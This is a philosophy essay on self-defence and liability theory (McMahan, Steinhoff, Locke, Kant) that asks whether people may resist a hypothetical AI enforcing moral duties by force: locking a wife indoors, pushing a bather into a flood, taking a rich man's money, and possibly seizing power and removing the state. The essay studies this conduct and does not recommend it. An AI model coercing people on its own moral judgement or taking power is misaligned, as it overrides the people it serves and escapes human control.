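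Some philosophers say an attacker forfeits his right against defensive force, and others say nobody ever had such a right while attacking. Victor Tadros holds more broadly that people are liable to any burden they have a duty to bear. For example, a taxpayer is liable to pay her taxes, although she has forfeited nothing. This view helps to explain how a bather who attacked nobody could be liable to a push. But it covers too much, since the unfaithful wife also has a duty to bear the frustration of staying at home, and so would be liable to it.

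A person who is liable to some harm is not liable to unlimited harm. If a woman is about to slap someone for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, her victim may not stop her with a flamethrower, because the harm would be out of proportion to the slap. *Narrow* proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm, and *wide* proportionality concerns harm to people who aren't. A victim may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens to do to him, but he may harm a bystander only to achieve a considerably greater good.

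Force must also be necessary. If breaking an attacker's arm would stop him just as reliably as killing him, killing him is wrong. But harm to a liable person counts for less, so the victim need not choose the option that does the least harm overall. A victim who could escape by jumping off a ledge and breaking his own arm may instead push his attacker off, even if the attacker breaks a leg.

A liable person normally has no right to defend himself. McMahan argues in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* that if others are justified in doing something to a person, and he has no right against their doing it, he can have no right to harm them to stop it. He thinks that in most realistic cases a liable person may not avoid the harm even by means that hurt no one. So a man about to assault a stranger may not punch someone who holds his arm to stop him, and probably may not wriggle free either.

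A person who is liable to be forced may resist only in rare cases. McMahan imagines a member of a terrorist organisation who plans to disarm its bomb tonight, which would save hundreds of people, but who is about to murder someone first. A police sniper is about to shoot him. He is liable to be shot, yet he may kill the sniper if this is the only way to stop the bomb. Saving hundreds of lives justifies his resistance, although he has no right of self-defence.

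### Infringing a right and violating it

The philosopher Judith Thomson says that anyone who acts against another person's right *infringes* it, and that they *violate* it only if the act is also wrong, all things considered. McMahan uses "infringe" only for justified cases, but Thomson's terms are simpler here.

Suppose a passer-by finds a man in a diabetic coma who will die within minutes without insulin. She breaks into an empty house where she knows there is plenty, and saves him. If the owner has a right that nobody break in, she infringes it, but few people would say she violates it.

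An AI that acts only on correct morality never violates a right, since a violation is wrong by definition. It could still infringe one, for example by locking the wife in because many lives depended on her staying home. The difficult question about resisting such an AI is therefore whether people may resist a justified infringement.

### When the enforcer is justified

McMahan's main example concerns five airmen in a just war. They will save 100 innocent civilians by bombing a military target, and nothing else can save those civilians. The explosion will also throw debris across a border and kill five villagers in a neutral country. McMahan assumes that the bombing is justified. The question is whether the villagers, who have an anti-aircraft gun, may shoot the plane down.

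Most people McMahan has asked say yes, and he once tried to defend that answer. He now thinks the answer is probably no, though he doesn't claim to have decisive arguments. The airmen are doing what they have most moral reason to do, so in his view they keep their right not to be killed. If they had lost it, neutral strangers would also be allowed to shoot them down, and perhaps even the soldiers who made the bombing necessary by threatening the civilians. He finds this very hard to believe. Killing the airmen isn't the lesser evil either, since it would kill five people to save five and leave another 100 to die.

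He also considers whether the villagers might have a special permission to put their own lives first, but rejects this because it would allow too much. Suppose a man can escape a murderer only by crossing a wobbly bridge, and must shake off an innocent woman sitting on it. Few people think he may do this, but a permission to put his own life first seems to allow it.

Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, replies that the airmen are liable, however good their reasons, because they threaten the rights of villagers who threaten nobody by living in their village. McMahan agrees that the villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right to life, so Steinhoff asks how they could have lost their right to defend it.

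He avoids McMahan's conclusion about strangers by separating liability from permission. An old oak tree has no right against being cut down, but that isn't a reason to cut it down. Similarly, a neutral stranger needs a reason to kill the airmen besides their liability, and has none. The villagers have a reason, because they will die otherwise.

Steinhoff adds 500 armed neighbours who will try to protect the five. If defending the villagers is wrong, all 500 seem to become liable, and the airmen may kill them to save 100 people. This is a serious problem for McMahan, though he could answer that a mission that kills so many people is no longer justified, regardless of who is liable.

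McMahan and Steinhoff agree that the owner of the insulin may not forcibly stop the passer-by. McMahan thinks her justification protects her, while Steinhoff thinks the owner must hold back for the sake of the dying man. In Steinhoff's variation of the example, the passer-by spitefully takes a much more expensive dose than she needs, and there is no time to exchange it. Her theft is now unjustified, but the owner still may not stop her, because the man would die. This seems correct, and it suggests that even if a person doesn't owe it to an enforcer not to resist, they may still have to let the enforcer continue for somebody else's sake.

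Steinhoff distinguishes losing property from losing life or limb. He thinks nobody can reasonably expect innocent people to die for strangers, so nobody can expect them not to fight back.

On both views, then, a rich man may not forcibly stop the AI from taking 6,000 if the money will save a hundred people tonight and nothing else can. He may have a claim to get it back later. The views differ if the AI throws a bather into a flood that will probably kill him, because that is the only way to save twenty children. Steinhoff's position lets him fight for his life. McMahan's is stricter, but he tentatively allows the villagers to save themselves by jamming the bomb doors from the ground, which would stop the mission without hurting the crew. Disabling a machine that has no right to go on working looks more like jamming the doors than like shooting down the plane.

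According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Helen Frowe holds that people usually *must* save others when they have a lesser-evil justification for doing so. If morality requires the engineer to divert the trolley, she argues, it can't also permit the workman to stop him, even harmlessly. A morally perfect AI would presumably do what morality required, so on Frowe's view its victims would have very little room to resist.

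### Defending a freedom to do wrong

Resisting someone who enforces an unenforceable duty seems odd, because the resister is fighting for the chance to do something she must not do. If the wife breaks the lock, the AI can point out that she has no good reason to want the door open.

But breaking the lock and meeting her lover are separate acts. She could break the lock, step outside to make her point, and go back in. If her duty is unenforceable, the AI has no complaint about the lock, but her husband still has a complaint if she goes on to meet her lover. Her permission to resist doesn't excuse the affair, just as a prisoner's right to escape an unlawful jail doesn't excuse a burglary he commits afterward.

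The two acts are harder to separate if she breaks the lock *in order to* meet her lover. Buying a rope is usually innocent, but not if the buyer means to strangle someone with it. Perhaps she likewise does something wrong as soon as she picks up the hammer. But on Steinhoff's distinction, even if she wrongs her husband by setting out to betray him, it doesn't follow that she wrongs the AI, which had no right to keep the door shut. So "she may resist" should mean that her resistance doesn't wrong the enforcer, whether or not she acts well.

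The bather can't so easily resist without doing wrong. If he pulls free and climbs back onto the bank, he defeats the AI and abandons the child in the same act. Even if the AI wronged him by pushing him in, he still has a duty to the child, and he has even less excuse for neglecting it now that he is in the water. He can object to the push afterwards.

What a person would do with her freedom can affect how much harm she may do to protect it, so someone who will certainly misuse it may have less to defend. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. The attack would only break Valerie's finger, but then she couldn't save Billy. It seems plausible that Valerie may hurt Amanda more than she could if only the finger were at stake. Similarly, a woman locked in on her way to her dying mother would be justified in doing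 more to get out than a woman locked in on her way to an affair.

The second woman may still be permitted some resistance. Jonathan Quong holds that the harm to which an attacker is liable depends on the importance of the right he threatens. The right not to be locked up is important even for people with bad plans, since captivity also puts the rest of their evening under someone else's control. But this argument weakens as the AI's restrictions become more precise. If it lets the wife go anywhere except her lover's flat, in practice she loses only the chance to be unfaithful. Those who think a will contrary to duty deserves no respect will say she then has nothing to defend, while those who think the decision is hers will say she still has something to defend, though it would be hard to justify hurting anyone for it.

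On Mill's view, forcing the wife might be wrong without wronging *her*, which raises a different problem. Liability theories usually require a threat to someone's rights, so she could not resist on this ground. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich challenge that requirement and argue that a threatener can be liable merely because he acts impermissibly, all things considered. That would give her grounds to resist an AI that was harming society by policing marriages. But she is also about to act impermissibly, by hurting her husband, so the same principle might make her liable to the lock in the first place.

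### What harm such a freedom could justify

The wife should start with whatever does the least damage. She can ask the AI to open the door, pick the lock, or break it. She doesn't have to risk her ankle by jumping from a first-floor window to spare the AI a broken lock, for the same reason the victim on the ledge doesn't have to jump.

Some would deny that this is self-defence, because nobody is attacking her body. Samuel Rickless objects that a person who wards off a threat to her property defends the property, not herself. Steinhoff counts defence against the violation of any claim-right as self-defence. The label matters less than how much harm she may do to defend the particular right, and most people would presumably allow her to push past a guard.

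It is more doubtful that she may seriously injure him. Losing an evening of freedom matters, but a broken skull would harm him for much longer. In *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, Steinhoff argues that appeals to the supreme value of life don't rule out lethal defence against theft or minor assault, and that people don't necessarily have a right not to be killed in such cases. Someone who agreed with him about theft could still hesitate here, because the wife will use her freedom to do wrong. She could justifiably use far more force against a guard who meant to hold her for years.

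The guard may also be blameless, for instance if the AI has persuaded him, on excellent evidence, that the wife's duty is enforceable. In *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats*, McMahan considers a blameless attacker who will break someone's arm. The victim could avoid all injury by breaking both the attacker's arms, or divide the harm by breaking one of the attacker's arms and accepting a broken finger. Dividing the harm seems fairer when the attacker isn't to blame. The wife might similarly have to accept a bruise or a delay to spare the guard a fracture. Quong would disagree, since he thinks that how blameworthy an attacker is doesn't change what is proportionate.

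If the AI has no right against damage, the wife doesn't have to weigh its interests. But other people may rely on it. Suppose she can open the door only by cutting a cable that also powers ventilators in a nearby hospital. The patients aren't liable to be harmed, so harming them could be justified only by a good far greater than the harm, and her freedom to leave the house isn't great enough. This limit could be very strict in practice, because a society that depended on an AI for power, medicine and transport could hardly disable it without hurting bystanders.

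Resistance to a superior agent may also be hopeless. If the wife can't escape whatever she does, hurting the guard isn't *necessary* for her escape, because it won't help her get out. This seems to require weak people to submit. Daniel Statman discusses a man surrounded by killers who can shoot one or two of them but can't save himself, and thinks that a theory that forbids him to shoot must be mistaken. Some philosophers say that the man defends his honour or moral status, and others that he protests against the wrong. Either idea would let the wife hammer on a door that will never open. But protesting can justify less harm than escaping could, and there is often a harmless way to protest.

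### Too much force in a good cause

Suppose the AI breaks the man's arm to stop him from hitting the stranger, although it could have held the arm still. His duty is enforceable, and a broken arm may be proportionate if the assault would have been serious. But the injury was unnecessary. Does it wrong *him*, or is it bad without wronging him?

*Internalists* think that people are liable only to necessary force, so the broken arm wrongs him. But this seems to let a would-be murderer fight back against a victim who could have escaped by parachute but shoots him instead. *Externalists* think that a person's liability depends on what he has done, not on what else the defender could do. On the standard version, unnecessary force is wrong but doesn't wrong the attacker. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against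 necessary defence, while culpable ones also lose certain rights against unnecessary defence, on a principle of reciprocity. Quong and Joanna Firth hold that even culpable attackers keep a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting.

Their view seems the most suitable for an AI. Reciprocity gives some support to a frightened victim who hits too hard, but the AI isn't frightened and the man hasn't attacked it. Necessity also depends on what a particular defender can do. A karate expert might act wrongly by failing to stop an attacker with one harmless blow, but someone who knows no karate wouldn't. An AI that can nearly always stop people without injuring them can therefore seldom justify an injury. It also couldn't justify one by deliberately disabling its gentler tools, just as a man who destroys his Taser so that he has to use his gun can't easily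 claim that shooting was necessary.

The attacker's permission to resist excessive force is still very limited. He can usually avoid the broken arm by giving up the attack, which he has to do anyway, so he loses nothing he had a right to keep. If the AI goes on twisting his arm after he has stopped, or tries to kill him over a slap, he may defend himself. The wife can also avoid being forced by promising to stay at home, but then she gives up the same choice that the force was taking from her.

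### Locke and Kant on resistance

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that anyone, including a ruler, who uses "force without right" enters a state of war with the person he uses it on, who may then resist him as an aggressor. But Locke allows resistance only to unjust and unlawful force, so his argument doesn't give a right to resist to the man whom the AI lawfully holds back from a stranger.

Locke's limits on resistance differ from modern ones. He would let a man kill a thief who has neither hurt him nor shown any wish to, because a thief who has a man in his power might go on to take everything else, whatever he says he wants. The same reasoning would let the wife resist an enforcer with a noble purpose, but it rests partly on uncertainty about what a captor will do next. If she knows that the AI will open the door at midnight and do nothing more, Locke's case for extreme measures is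 much weaker.

He also thinks that people should go to court when a court can still help them. A traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at swordpoint, even if there is hardly any money in it. But if he leaves 100 pounds with someone who then refuses to return it, he may not even hurt that person, although the loss is far greater. This is because the law can recover the money later but can't bring the traveller back to life. A court could likewise order the AI to return the rich man's 6,000. It couldn't give the wife her evening back, though it might compensate her.

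In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant denies that a people has any right to rebel, even against what it considers an unbearable abuse of supreme authority. He argues that such a right would need a public law permitting resistance, and the highest legislation would then contain a provision that it was not the highest. Someone would also have to judge between the people and their ruler, and the people would be judging their own case. Kant allows subjects to complain and a parliament to refuse some of the government's demands, but neither may use force.

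Whether Kant's argument about supreme authority covers the AI depends on the AI's position. If a legislature banned infidelity and appointed the AI to enforce the ban, Kant would apparently tell the wife to complain but stay inside, even if the law was unjust. If the AI acts on its own initiative within a working state, it is a private enforcer, however powerful, and the argument doesn't protect it. She may call the police, and resisting the AI isn't rebellion.

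Resisting an AI that acts outside any civil condition, perhaps because it has removed the state, wouldn't be rebellion in Kant's sense. He forbids rebellion because it destroys a public legal order, and here there is none to destroy. He elsewhere calls force without freedom and law "barbarism". An AI that enforced morality person by person, on its own judgement, would fit that description even if its judgement was perfect. People would still have a duty to set up a civil condition, so Kant would not approve of resistance that aimed only at letting everyone do as they chose.

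Kant, however, tells subjects not to inquire into the origin of the authority over them in order to resist it, and he says that once a revolution has succeeded, people must obey the new order. So his prohibition on resistance might eventually cover the AI, even though it seized power. If the AI went on to establish public laws, courts and a legislature that acted in everyone's name, people would owe obedience to that order, but they would not owe it merely because the AI held power.

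### The four cases

McMahan has an example that resembles the rich man's case. Suppose he has a duty to give a large sum to charity but is away climbing a mountain. He doesn't think the charity may take the money from his account, although the passer-by may take insulin from an absent owner who would have had a duty to hand it over. He admits he isn't sure what the difference is. Without an agreed account of which duties are enforceable, what resistance is permitted depends on which account one accepts. The table assumes that the AI uses no more force than it needs and no wider catastrophe is at stake.

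| Duty | Is it enforceable, and on which view? | What resistance is permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to assault a stranger | Yes, for Smith, Mill, Locke, Kant and Cruft | None, unless the force becomes excessive and stopping the attack won't end it |
| To pull a drowning child out | Yes, for Feinberg and Cruft, if the AI can't save the child itself | None; the bather may protect himself from needless injury but must go on with the rescue |
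| To pull a drowning child out | No, for Smith (among equals) and Nozick, or for Kant where no public law requires rescue | Pulling free doesn't wrong the enforcer, but it is still wrong because the child will die |
| To give to people in severe need | Yes, through an authorised tax, on Ripstein's reading of Kant | Complaint, voting and legal appeal, but no force |
| To give to people in severe need | No, for Kant, if the AI takes the money on its own authority | Blocking the transfer or going to court, without seriously hurting anyone; he still ought to give |
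| To stay faithful in a monogamous marriage | No, if the decision is the wife's to make, as defenders of a right to do wrong can argue | Breaking the lock or pushing past a guard, without serious injury or harm to bystanders; she still ought not to go |
| To stay faithful in a monogamous marriage | Perhaps unwise to enforce, but no wrong to her, on Mill's view | None on her own account, unless wrongful force that wrongs nobody in particular can also make an enforcer liable |
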